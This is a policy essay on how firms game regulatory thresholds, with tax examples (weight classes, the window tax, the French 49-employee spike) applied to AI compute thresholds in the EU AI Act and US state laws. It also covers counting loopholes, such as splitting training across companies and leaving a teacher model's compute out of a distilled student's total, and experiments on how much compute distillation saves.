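Many manufacturers did add weight to their cars. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, found 3.75 times as many models at 1,520 kg as a smooth distribution would have, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kg. When the government redrew the weight classes in 2009, the clusters moved to the new boundaries. Ito and Sallee estimate that the rules led manufacturers to make about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kg. They assumed that no car moved up more than one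 class, so the true increase may be larger.

Heavier cars burn more fuel, so this response worked against the purpose of the rule. They are also more dangerous to everyone outside them. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate that the extra weight on each year's new cars would cause about 103 additional deaths over the cars' lifetimes.

The weight classes brought manufacturers' compliance costs closer together by easing the target for makers of large cars, who would have found a single target very expensive to meet. Ito and Sallee show that a single target with tradable credits would have done this better, without rewarding manufacturers for making heavier cars. The revenue test in the American AI laws resembles the weight classes because it eases some developers' duties based on something other than the danger their models pose.

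### Forty-nine employees, at least on paper

French companies take on extra legal duties when they reach 50 employees, including staff representation and profit sharing. Official business data show a spike in firms with 49 employees and a lasting drop in the number of firms above that size. Economists long treated this as evidence that these duties stop firms from growing.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and estimated that crossing the 50-employee threshold was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The published version puts the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP in its main scenario, in which wages do not fall easily. Gourio and Roys (2012), in *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation*, also start from the spike at 49 employees, but they model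 the rules as a one-off cost when a firm first reaches 50 employees plus a continuing payroll tax.

Ten years later Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, checked the headcounts against social security records of individual workers. The spike and the drop appear in tax documents, where employers declare their own size, but not in the firm sizes rebuilt from those records. The researchers conclude that a large share of employers misstate their headcount. The Institut des politiques publiques, the French research institute behind the work, adds in *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees* that enforcement is too weak to stop them, and warns against cost estimates that assume firms obey the rules.

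The two sources count employees slightly differently, and differences of one or two workers could blur a sharp spike at 49. But they could hardly hide a lasting shortage of firms above 50, so the absence of a drop there is the more telling result. It suggests that much of the apparent loss of jobs and growth never occurred, because firms grew past 50 without reporting it. Workers in those firms probably went without protections the law gave them, so the result does not show that the rules were harmless or pointless.

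### How much, and of what

*Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a survey of thresholds in tax systems, distinguishes quantity notches from characteristic notches. At a *quantity notch*, the tax jumps when the amount of something passes a number, such as ten windows or 500 million yen of sales. At a *characteristic notch*, the tax jumps when a thing moves from one category to another. Fuel-economy ratings and vehicle weight fall in the second group because they are product features that determine which rate or target applies.

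Characteristic notches tend to produce new products. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles more lightly than cars, manufacturers built a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered rear seats soon came on the market. Each vehicle just met the legal definition of the lower-taxed category but could serve most of the purposes of the higher-taxed one.

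Quantity notches also depend on how the quantity is defined. In one part of Jerusalem in 2010, the property tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre for apartments of up to 120 square metres, and 54.70 shekels per square metre on the whole area of larger ones. Slemrod reports, as hearsay, that some people bought two adjacent apartments and knocked down the wall between them, which gave them the larger space while the tax office still counted two small apartments. The Japanese companies did much the same thing with sales.

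A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a quantity notch, but applying it also requires deciding which computations count as training and which training runs belong to the same model. A developer close to the threshold can either use less compute or change how its compute is classified, and changing the classification may be far easier.

### Responsiveness is partly a choice

Economists summarise people's response to a tax as an elasticity. If that response is treated as a fact about the people taxed, a high elasticity is an argument for low taxes. In a simple model with a single flat rate, the rate that raises the most revenue is 1 / (1 + e), where e is the elasticity. Revenue peaks at a rate of 50% if e is 1, and at 80% if e is 0.25.

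Joel Slemrod and Wojciech Kopczuk challenged this reading in *The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income* (2002). The elasticity depends on how easily people can move income out of the tax base, which governments influence by choosing what the law counts and how well to enforce it. If a tax covers wages but not company cars, employers will pay people in company cars, and reported wages will look very sensitive to the tax rate. Once the law counts the cars as well, reported income will look much less sensitive, even though workers' preferences haven't changed. In the formula, this change in the law moves e from 1 towards 0.25.

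Because a broader base costs money to run, the government in Slemrod and Kopczuk's model doesn't try to drive the elasticity to zero. It widens the base and tightens enforcement until the next improvement would cost more than it is worth. The hearth tax looks better by this standard. Its collectors had to enter people's homes, but they got a count that was hard to fake. Parliament later taxed windows, which were cheaper and less intrusive to count, and people bricked them up to avoid the tax.

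The same reasoning applies to compute. If developers turn out to be very good at staying under a threshold, the threshold may be unworkable, or the rule may leave out something they can use instead. For example, the European Commission's guidelines leave a teacher model's training out of the student's total. How strongly developers respond to the 10^25 FLOP threshold therefore depends partly on how the Commission defines and checks the count.

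### Four tests for a base

The cases suggest four questions to ask about anything a government proposes to count.

1. *How cheap are the substitutes?* A dark room was a poor substitute for a bright one, and people still accepted it to save a few shillings. A separate company for the delivery trucks did nearly everything the old division had done.
2. *Can the unit be divided?* Companies and apartments can. A car cannot, which is why manufacturers had to redesign theirs.
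3. *Who does the measuring?* French employers reported their own headcounts. English assessors counted windows themselves, and American carmakers have to report and average every valid fuel test, so they cannot keep repeating a test and submit only the best result.
4. *Does the count track the real target?* Fuel ratings follow fuel use fairly closely, windows followed wealth loosely, and in Japan extra weight earned an easier target while raising fuel use.

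A base can do well on some of these questions and fail on another. After 1747 the window count was fairly accurate, but windows were a poor proxy. Headcount is a sensible way to tell large employers from small ones, but the French authorities let the employers do the counting. Better measurement would have helped in France but done very little for the window tax. Similarly, auditing chip-hours for training compute would address the third question but not the first.

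Regulators also need to ask the fourth question again after the rule takes effect. Before the window tax of 1696, the number of windows was probably a fair guide to wealth, because nobody had a tax reason to brick them up. Evidence that compute predicted capability among models trained before the thresholds existed is limited in the same way, because developers then had no threshold to avoid.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

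Japan's tax office could not study every company that founded a subsidiary, and Parliament could not investigate every bricked-up window, so both needed a rule that worked for thousands of taxpayers without examining each one. Only a few dozen developers are near the compute thresholds, so a regulator can read each developer's technical reports and ask questions. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Both make some kinds of gaming harder than they were under the window tax.

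However, a tax can tolerate gaming that a safety rule cannot. The treasury loses only a little money if one new subsidiary in ten exists to avoid tax, but if one highly capable model in ten escapes oversight, it may be the one that most needed it. Most tax studies measure the average response, which is of little use for judging that risk.

AI technology also changes much faster than windows did. A window let in about as much light in 1850 as in 1750, so a fixed count kept roughly the same meaning. A compute count becomes a worse measure of its target as training methods improve, even if nobody is trying to avoid the threshold.

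Some developers may want to be above the threshold. Oates and Schwab mention people who built houses with many windows to show off their wealth, and Sallee and Slemrod suspect that some buyers of very expensive sports cars see poor mileage as a sign of performance. A large training run can also impress investors and customers, and a company that advertises the size of its run will find it harder to tell a regulator that the run was small.

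## Legal analysis: what counts as one model's training

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, tests it, and then trains it further with another 1.5 × 10^24. Neither stage alone reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but their total of 1.05 × 10^25 exceeds it. The AI Act's presumption of systemic risk therefore applies only if both stages count towards the same total. Japan's tax office faced a similar question when a trucking group founded a second company at the same address as the first.

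When one developer does all the work on a model, the EU clearly counts it as one model's training. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation, and Recital 111 extends this to the "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life, and anything the developer does to the model after that, before or after release, belongs to the same model. The developer therefore can't restart the count by renaming the second stage. It should estimate the total before the large run begins and keep tracking it afterwards, because the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training is complete.

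The guidelines are only the Commission's reading of the Act, and the EU's Court of Justice could reject it. So far, though, the political argument has been about how high the threshold should be. Bertuzzi reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law that delayed and simplified other parts of the AI Act, did not change the figure in Article 51. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes the same threshold but gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, while the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025.

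### What goes into the total

California's SB 53 has a much shorter counting rule. The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. The table compares this with the EU's rules.

| Computation | EU AI Act, under the 2025 guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
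| Fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts, except for training a separate reward model | Counts; no mention of reward models |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts if the data are private, including samples thrown away | No mention |
| Discarded runs | Do not count if the only benefit was what people learned | No mention |
| Changes by another company | That company normally takes on duties only above one third of the original compute | Covers only a developer that itself used more than 10^26 operations |
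| Distillation | The teacher's training does not count | No mention |

California's list may not be complete. The state could argue that computing power used to generate synthetic data counts as computing power used to train a model, and a developer could argue that it does not.

Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million. The final version adopted California's definition, which has no such clause, so New York appears to have dropped the rule. If so, the law covers a distilled model only if its own total compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

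As a general principle, the Commission says developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. But it doesn't have to count failed experiments that contributed only to its engineers' knowledge. Neither rule clearly covers a developer that trains three full models and releases the best one. The rejected models helped the developer find the best one, much as the 90 rejected samples helped it find the best 10, but they contributed nothing directly to the released model's parameters.

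The rules on synthetic data and distillation can also combine in odd ways. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and its developer uses it to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training text for a student with 100 billion parameters. By the formulas in the first section, training the student takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the text takes 5 × 10^24. The student's total is 8 × 10^24, which is under the threshold because it excludes the compute used to train the teacher. If the developer had generated 25 trillion tokens and kept only one in five, generating the text alone would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, putting the student well over the threshold.

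Publishing the text would change the answer again, because the Commission doesn't count the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data. Its reason is that such data may be indistinguishable from the rest of the public internet. That makes sense for a company that downloads the data unknowingly, but less so for the company that generated the data and knows how much computation that took. The guidelines have no exception for the second case.

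### When another company does the second stage

Suppose that company A trains the model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it, and an unrelated company B adds the other 1.5 × 10^24. Under the EU guidelines, B normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. B uses 17% of that amount, so it doesn't. A's model is still at 9 × 10^24. The modified model took 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in all, but normally neither company would have to notify the Commission.

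If B instead used 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 39% of the original model's compute, it would become a provider. Under the guidelines, developers should also count the compute used to produce any existing weights (parameters) they build on. The most natural reading seems to be that B's total would be 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, though the European Commission doesn't work through this case.

Splitting training between two companies can therefore avoid coverage, but only to a limited extent. If A stopped just below 10^25 FLOP and B then used just under a third of that amount, the total could reach nearly 1.33 × 10^25 without either company being covered. The one-third figure is only indicative, however. The underlying test is whether B significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission can still designate a model that the compute thresholds miss.

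The Commission chose a relative cutoff because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute. If B can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, a fixed cutoff applies instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose. The resulting cutoff of about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP is about one-ninetieth of the one B would face if it knew A's total. B's 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP would then make it a provider, but without A's total, B couldn't tell whether the combined model had passed 10^25 FLOP.

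Hiring a contractor wouldn't help A, since work done on A's behalf counts as A's own. The Commission may also treat A as the one modifying the model if B fine-tunes it through an online service while A keeps the weights. These tests depend on who actually has control, so they are harder to satisfy on paper than Japan's rule against splitting companies was.

California leaves a wider gap. Its law applies to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. If company A used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and an unrelated company B used 9 × 10^25 more to train it further, the model would have taken 1.8 × 10^26 operations, but neither company would have used enough to be covered.

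Developers can also combine models that they trained separately, for example by averaging their weights. The EU guidelines require the total to include the compute behind all the combined weights, so merging three models of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each produces one of 1.2 × 10^25. The total is less obvious when the models share a base model. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two versions with 1.5 × 10^24 each, and merges them. Counting the base once gives 9 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold, while counting it with each version gives 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. The Commission surely means the first method, because the base run happened only once.

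### Four loopholes and their proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examined four techniques that can raise capability without raising the count: fine-tuning, reusing existing models, expanding them, and using more computation per answer. They compared the AI Act with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047, neither of which is in force.

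The executive order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, had a fine-tuning rule that applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A fine-tuned version of such a model would have been covered if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Pistillo and Villalobos read this to mean that a model trained with 10^25 operations could have received any amount of fine-tuning without being covered. SB 53 explicitly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which closes this gap for developers that do all the training themselves.

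An earlier draft of SB 1047 instead covered any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That definition would have kept up with better training methods, but developers would have had to forecast benchmark results to find out whether the law applied to them.

The second technique, model reuse, includes distillation and two relatives from reinforcement learning. In *kickstarting*, a new model learns from an older one's demonstrations but is free to overtake it. In *reincarnation*, a developer uses previously trained models to train the next one faster. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that these methods cut the compute needed by up to about ten times, and they propose two repairs:

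- cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold, whatever the student's own total
- lower the threshold about tenfold for models built this way, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States

New York's original distillation clause resembled the first repair, with a minimum cost added. When Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, the AI Act's treatment of teacher models was still unsettled. The Commission later decided in its guidelines not to count them. The second repair depends on an estimate of the largest savings, so it would also cover many student models that saved far less.

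They also describe a developer that trains a large "incognito" teacher, never releases it, and sells only the student. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service. A court would have to decide whether generating the training data for a commercial student is such a process. If it is, the teacher has to meet the systemic-risk rules itself, and leaving its compute out of the student's total matters much less.

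*Model expansion* means adding new parameters to a trained model and then training the larger version. Pistillo and Villalobos cite experiments in which this saved 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. They suggest halving the thresholds for expanded models, or cutting them to a fifth to be cautious. The Commission's rule on existing weights already requires developers to count the first, smaller run. The count still wouldn't include the compute saved, but that is true of any efficient training method. It is hard to see why expansion should have a special threshold when better data or a better architecture doesn't.

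To account for heavier inference, Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting the extra computation per request into equivalent training compute and adding it to the total. In their example, a thousandfold increase in inference is worth about a hundredfold increase in training, which would lift a model from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. This would be difficult to administer because a developer knows its training total when the run ends, but a customer can later have the same model use much more computation per answer. The customer could therefore push the model over the threshold long after its release. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that enforcement would be hard, especially in mathematics and coding, and that the cost of each answer might discourage developers from using this route. They also note that most of the savings they rely on come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them.

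### Testing the 15% rule

Their proposal for fine-tuning is the most precise. They would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or in total over several.

The figure comes from data on Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind described in 2022. Researchers measure how badly a model predicts text by its *loss*, and lower is better. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, losses in the Chinchilla data have a standard deviation of about 1%, so a fall of 2% is large enough to be a real improvement with 95% confidence. They assume that loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The increase in compute that produces a 2% fall is then

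0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15%.

The problem with this calculation is that the exponent of about 0.15 in the fitted Chinchilla formula describes only the part of the loss above a floor that no amount of training removes. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the floor. Training the same model on 15% more text would lower its total loss by only about 0.3%. A 2% fall would take about 2.6 times as much text. For ordinary continued training, then, the 15% cutoff is far too low by its own standard.

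The 15% threshold is probably too high for other kinds of training. OpenAI trained its o1 model to reason at length before answering. The research group Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o, with extra training that took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. With that training and more time to reason, scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. The 15% rule would have counted none of the extra training. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a case in which fine-tuning with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute drastically improved a model's performance on practical tasks.

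No single percentage could work for both cases, because the effect of extra compute depends on how the developer uses it. A cutoff also creates another notch. In the example at the start of this section, the second stage was 16.7% of the first, so it would count and the model would cross 10^25. If the developer trimmed the second stage to 1.3 × 10^24, or 14.4% of the first, the count would drop to 9 × 10^24, even though the actual total would be 1.03 × 10^25.

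One of Pistillo and Villalobos's illustrations doesn't follow from their rule. They suggest that a 15% cutoff would make models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations subject to the American threshold of 10^26. Such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning to reach that threshold, more than five times as many as its original training used.

They chose not to count everything because they didn't want the training that makes models safer and more helpful to push a model over the threshold, and because regulators could hardly track the more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on one popular website. The second concern applies to outside companies, and some cutoff is sensible for them. A developer already knows how much compute it has used on its own model, and fine-tuning typically adds less than 1% to the cost of pre-training, so counting all of it adds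 little burden and removes the incentive to stop at 14%. The EU counts all of the developer's compute and applies a cutoff to everyone else, which seems better than a single 15% rule for both.

### Number formats

Chips can store numbers at different levels of precision. An Nvidia H100 can do roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

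Giving operations equal weight regardless of their precision is the safer choice. If the rule gave an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, a developer could halve its count by switching formats, while training the same number of parameters on the same number of tokens. With equal weights, switching formats still saves time and money but doesn't change the count.

Number format complicates the check on chip-hours described in the first section. Five million H100-hours at half of peak speed come to about 9 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit format and about 1.8 × 10^25 in 8-bit, so an inspector who knows only the chip-hours can't tell which side of the EU's 10^25 threshold the model is on. Chip-hours can also overstate the legal total. To save memory, developers sometimes discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, and the Commission lets them leave out this repeated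 work. Repeating every forward pass would add a third to the operations the chips perform without changing the legal total.

The EU threshold in Article 51 counts "floating point operations", whereas the American thresholds also count integer operations, which use only whole numbers. On a literal reading, the EU's count would therefore exclude a model trained with integer arithmetic. This gap is mostly theoretical for now, since large training runs rely on floating-point arithmetic. The Commission could close it with a sentence in its guidelines.

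### One model, many data centres

Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. In late 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that this could break compute thresholds. Whether it does depends on what the threshold applies to.

The AI Act and the American state laws set thresholds for models. A run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP crosses the EU's threshold whether it takes place in one building or four, so moving part of the work elsewhere has no legal effect.

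Thresholds for data centres or their customers work differently because they can apply to each site separately. Executive Order 14110 also required reports on computing clusters in a single data centre that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each would together have exceeded that capacity, but neither would have had to report. SB 1047 would have made data centre operators check the identity of any customer using enough compute to train a covered model. As Ball pointed out, a customer could stay below such a limit by dividing the run among three or four sites.

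Dividing a run is not easy, because the chips must constantly exchange updates to the model, and distance slows the exchange. Ball was unsure whether it would work across data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. He wasn't very worried about the leading AI companies hiding their runs this way. They want to train across several sites anyway, because a single site may not have enough electricity. A run spread over four sites is therefore only weak evidence of gaming.

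The main difficulty with thresholds on models is evidence. If four operators each host a quarter of a run, none of them has records of the whole run, and only the developer can easily add up the four parts. A regulator would need to collect records from all four and show that they belong to the same model.

### Why the sum itself is becoming less informative

All of these rules are meant to count all the compute used to train a model. In a 2025 essay written with policy writers at Google DeepMind, Epoch AI argued that even a complete count is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Google DeepMind has an interest in the question because it develops models that these laws cover, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.

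When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. The total across all stages therefore mostly measured pre-training, and more pre-training fairly reliably produced a better model. Training for reasoning has changed this. Epoch estimates that it yields much more capability per operation than further pre-training, at least once a strong base model exists. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training. In 2025, developers' compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

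Two models with the same total training compute can therefore differ widely in ability, depending on how their developers divided it. A developer that wants to stay at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP can move operations from pre-training to reasoning training and get a more capable model, while still reporting every operation accurately. Developers have good commercial reasons to do this anyway, so a regulator would struggle to call it avoidance.

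Some of the work behind these gains isn't counted. Reinforcement learning often depends on a separate reward model that scores the main model's attempts. OpenAI's researchers gave such a system much of the credit for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. Epoch estimates that for Microsoft's phi-4 it took about a quarter as much as pre-training, though phi-4 is an extreme case. The EU counts this compute if the data are private, whereas Biden's executive order did not.

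The obvious fix is a weighted sum that counts an operation of reasoning training for more than one of pre-training, but nobody knows the right weights. They may also change, because the value of reasoning training depends on the quality of both the base model and the reward model. Published weights would give developers a reason to relabel heavily weighted operations as lightly weighted ones, and the boundary between the stages is partly a matter of convention. Pistillo and Villalobos note that pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in their amount, data and effects.

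Epoch sees a role for compute thresholds because the most capable models will probably still come from developers that spend the most on compute. It recommends combining the thresholds with tests of what models can do, and considering rules for particular uses of AI or for whole companies.

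## Training experiments: how much compute distillation saves

The EU does not count the compute used to train a teacher model toward its student's total. How much this matters depends on how much training compute a good teacher saves. In experiments published since 2025, the savings varied with what the student was learning. A teacher saves only a little when it helps a student learn to predict ordinary text, and running the teacher can use more compute than it saves. The savings look far larger when a model that has finished pre-training learns to reason from a teacher's worked solutions, and that step uses so little compute that it barely adds to the student's FLOP count.

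### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a passage. The training software then adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable and all others less probable. If the passage is "She poured the tea into the" and the next word is "cup", the adjustment makes "mug" less probable, although "mug" would have been nearly as good.

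Distillation adds a teacher that has already been through this. The developer runs the teacher on the same passage, and it might give "cup" 70%, "mug" 20% and "sink" 1%. The software then pushes the student towards the whole set of probabilities, so one position in the text carries information about thousands of possible tokens. Leaving out a small stabilising term, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the quantity that the software minimises at each position as

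loss = −(1 − λ) × log q(actual token) − λ × Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where q is the student's probability for a token, p is the teacher's, and the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If λ is 0, this is ordinary training. If λ is 1, the student learns only from the teacher.

To match the teacher's probabilities, a developer needs access to them, and both models normally need the same tokenizer. A developer without that access can have the teacher answer questions and train the student on the text of the answers as if people had written them. In that case, λ is 0 and the "actual token" is the one the teacher produced. Each token carries less information this way, but anyone who can buy the teacher's output can use this method.

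Many leading developers now use a variant called on-policy distillation, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). The student generates its own answers and the teacher scores every token in them. This gives the student much more feedback per attempt than reinforcement learning, which usually gives one score for the whole attempt. Qwen3's developers say that distilling their small models took about a tenth of the chip-hours that reinforcement learning would have needed.

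### Small savings in pre-training

Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple and Oxford, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss to within about 1%. Their cost equation, written with the approximations from the first section, has three terms:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × student parameters × student tokens
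+ 2 × teacher parameters × student tokens
+ 6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens

The terms are the cost of training the student, running the teacher over the student's text, and training the teacher.

If a teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training, but only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students. Beyond that, ordinary training does just as well. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is always the better use of compute. Distillation can still be worthwhile if the developer uses the teacher for several students or as a product in its own right.

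In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teacher models with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens of text. They used each to help train a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. The best teachers cut the student's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 4.3% on familiar kinds of text and raised its average benchmark accuracy by 4.3%.

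Lu and Liu also trained ordinary models of the student's size on more text, which allows a rough estimate of how much compute distillation saves. Their best students did about as well as ordinary models trained on 70 to 85 billion tokens, so distillation reduced the student's own training compute by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.7. But running an 8-billion-parameter teacher over the student's text takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, while training the student takes 5 × 10^20. With the teacher's compute included, the best result on unfamiliar text took about 1.5 times as much compute as matching it by training the student on more tokens.

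A stronger teacher can help the student less. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student raised the student's accuracy by 4.3%, while one nearly five times larger raised it by 2.8%. Busbridge and colleagues found the same effect, which they call the capacity gap. When the teacher is too strong, the student can no longer imitate it well.

These results all come from small models. Even the largest run in *Distillation Scaling Laws* can't have used much more than 4 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/250 of the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the exact factors are weak evidence about savings at that scale.

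### Larger savings for reasoning

The best-documented distilled reasoning models were trained on the output of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used R1 to generate 800,000 samples and fine-tuned smaller open models on them, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, DeepSeek trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no distillation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of mathematics problems and one of graduate-level science questions.

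| Model | AIME 2024 (maths) | MATH-500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Same 32B base, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The distilled 32B model beat the one trained by reinforcement learning on all three tests, by more than 25 points on AIME. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the 800,000 samples contain about 4 billion tokens and that R1's own training took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. By the usual formulas, generating the samples took about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the 32B student on them for one pass took about 8 × 10^20. Together that is about 0.03% of R1's training compute. This figure excludes the samples DeepSeek threw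 away and the base model's pre-training, which is by far the largest part of the student's total compute.

Even 4 billion tokens may be more than a narrow skill requires. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), researchers fine-tuned the same base model on R1's solutions to 920 past competition problems, and the resulting model consistently beat models trained with reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of problems.

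DeepSeek's paper describes fine-tuning the R1 students on samples, and Hugging Face also says they learned from text alone. Epoch AI instead describes them as having learned from the teacher's probabilities. The difference matters for oversight because a customer can collect a model's text without having access to its probabilities.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved student models several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute on MATH alone, but only several-fold on GPQA. Its guess for broad ability, which it calls weak, is also a several-fold saving, probably less than tenfold. The evidence is thin. For example, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested an allowance of up to tenfold, but it rests on experiments from 2024 or earlier and is now mostly of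 historical interest.

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) shows that when students of equal size are compared, part of the apparent benefit from the teacher comes from extra training, which a FLOP count includes. One teacher answered the same questions twice, once briefly and once with its reasoning written out, and students of five sizes trained on each set of answers. The reasoning texts were 5 to 20 times longer. At equal size, students trained on reasoning usually did better, and on open-ended maths a 3-billion-parameter one narrowly beat a 14-billion-parameter one trained on short answers. At equal training compute, the advantage mostly vanished, and reasoning text was competitive only on open-ended tasks with students of 7 billion parameters or more. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers matched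 a 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning while using a fifth of the training compute.

Even the small savings matter to a developer deciding whether to stay under a threshold. Cutting a planned run from 2 × 10^25 to 10^25 FLOP gives up one doubling of compute. Distillation worth a factor of 1.5 would recover more than half of that, and a factor of two would recover all of it. This holds only if the developer wouldn't have distilled the larger model too. Most developers now distil routinely, so they would probably recover less than the raw savings.

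### Where students fall short

The R1 students did not inherit everything their teacher could do, which would have been the worst case for a compute threshold. Their MATH-500 scores held up well as model size decreased, but their AIME and GPQA scores fell quickly. The smallest student beat GPT-4o by 9 points on MATH-500 and lost to it by 16 on GPQA, where guessing alone would score about 25%. Epoch AI reports a similar weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse at recalling facts, and it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. According to ASIS International, a memo by White House official Michael Kratsios also qualified its claim, warning of distilled products that appear comparable "on select benchmarks".

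Training on a narrow subject can also damage other skills. When Boizard and colleagues trained students only on maths, the smallest student scored 8.2% on general open-ended tasks after training on written-out reasoning, compared with 31.8% after training on short answers. The 14-billion-parameter student lost only 1.6 points on these tasks and gained on general multiple-choice questions. Models near 10^24 FLOP are usually larger still, so regulators may get little reassurance from this weakness. The largest student still trailed its teacher after general training, scoring 75% on open-ended maths against the teacher's 92%.

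Lu and Liu's results seem to point the other way. Their students' gains over ordinary models of the same size were larger on 11 unfamiliar bodies of text, including computer code, court judgments and medical questions, than on the kind of text the students had trained on. The best gain was 8.9%, about twice the best gain on familiar text. The R1 scores, however, compare students with their teacher, and a distilled model can handle unfamiliar material better than an ordinary model of its size but still worse than its teacher.

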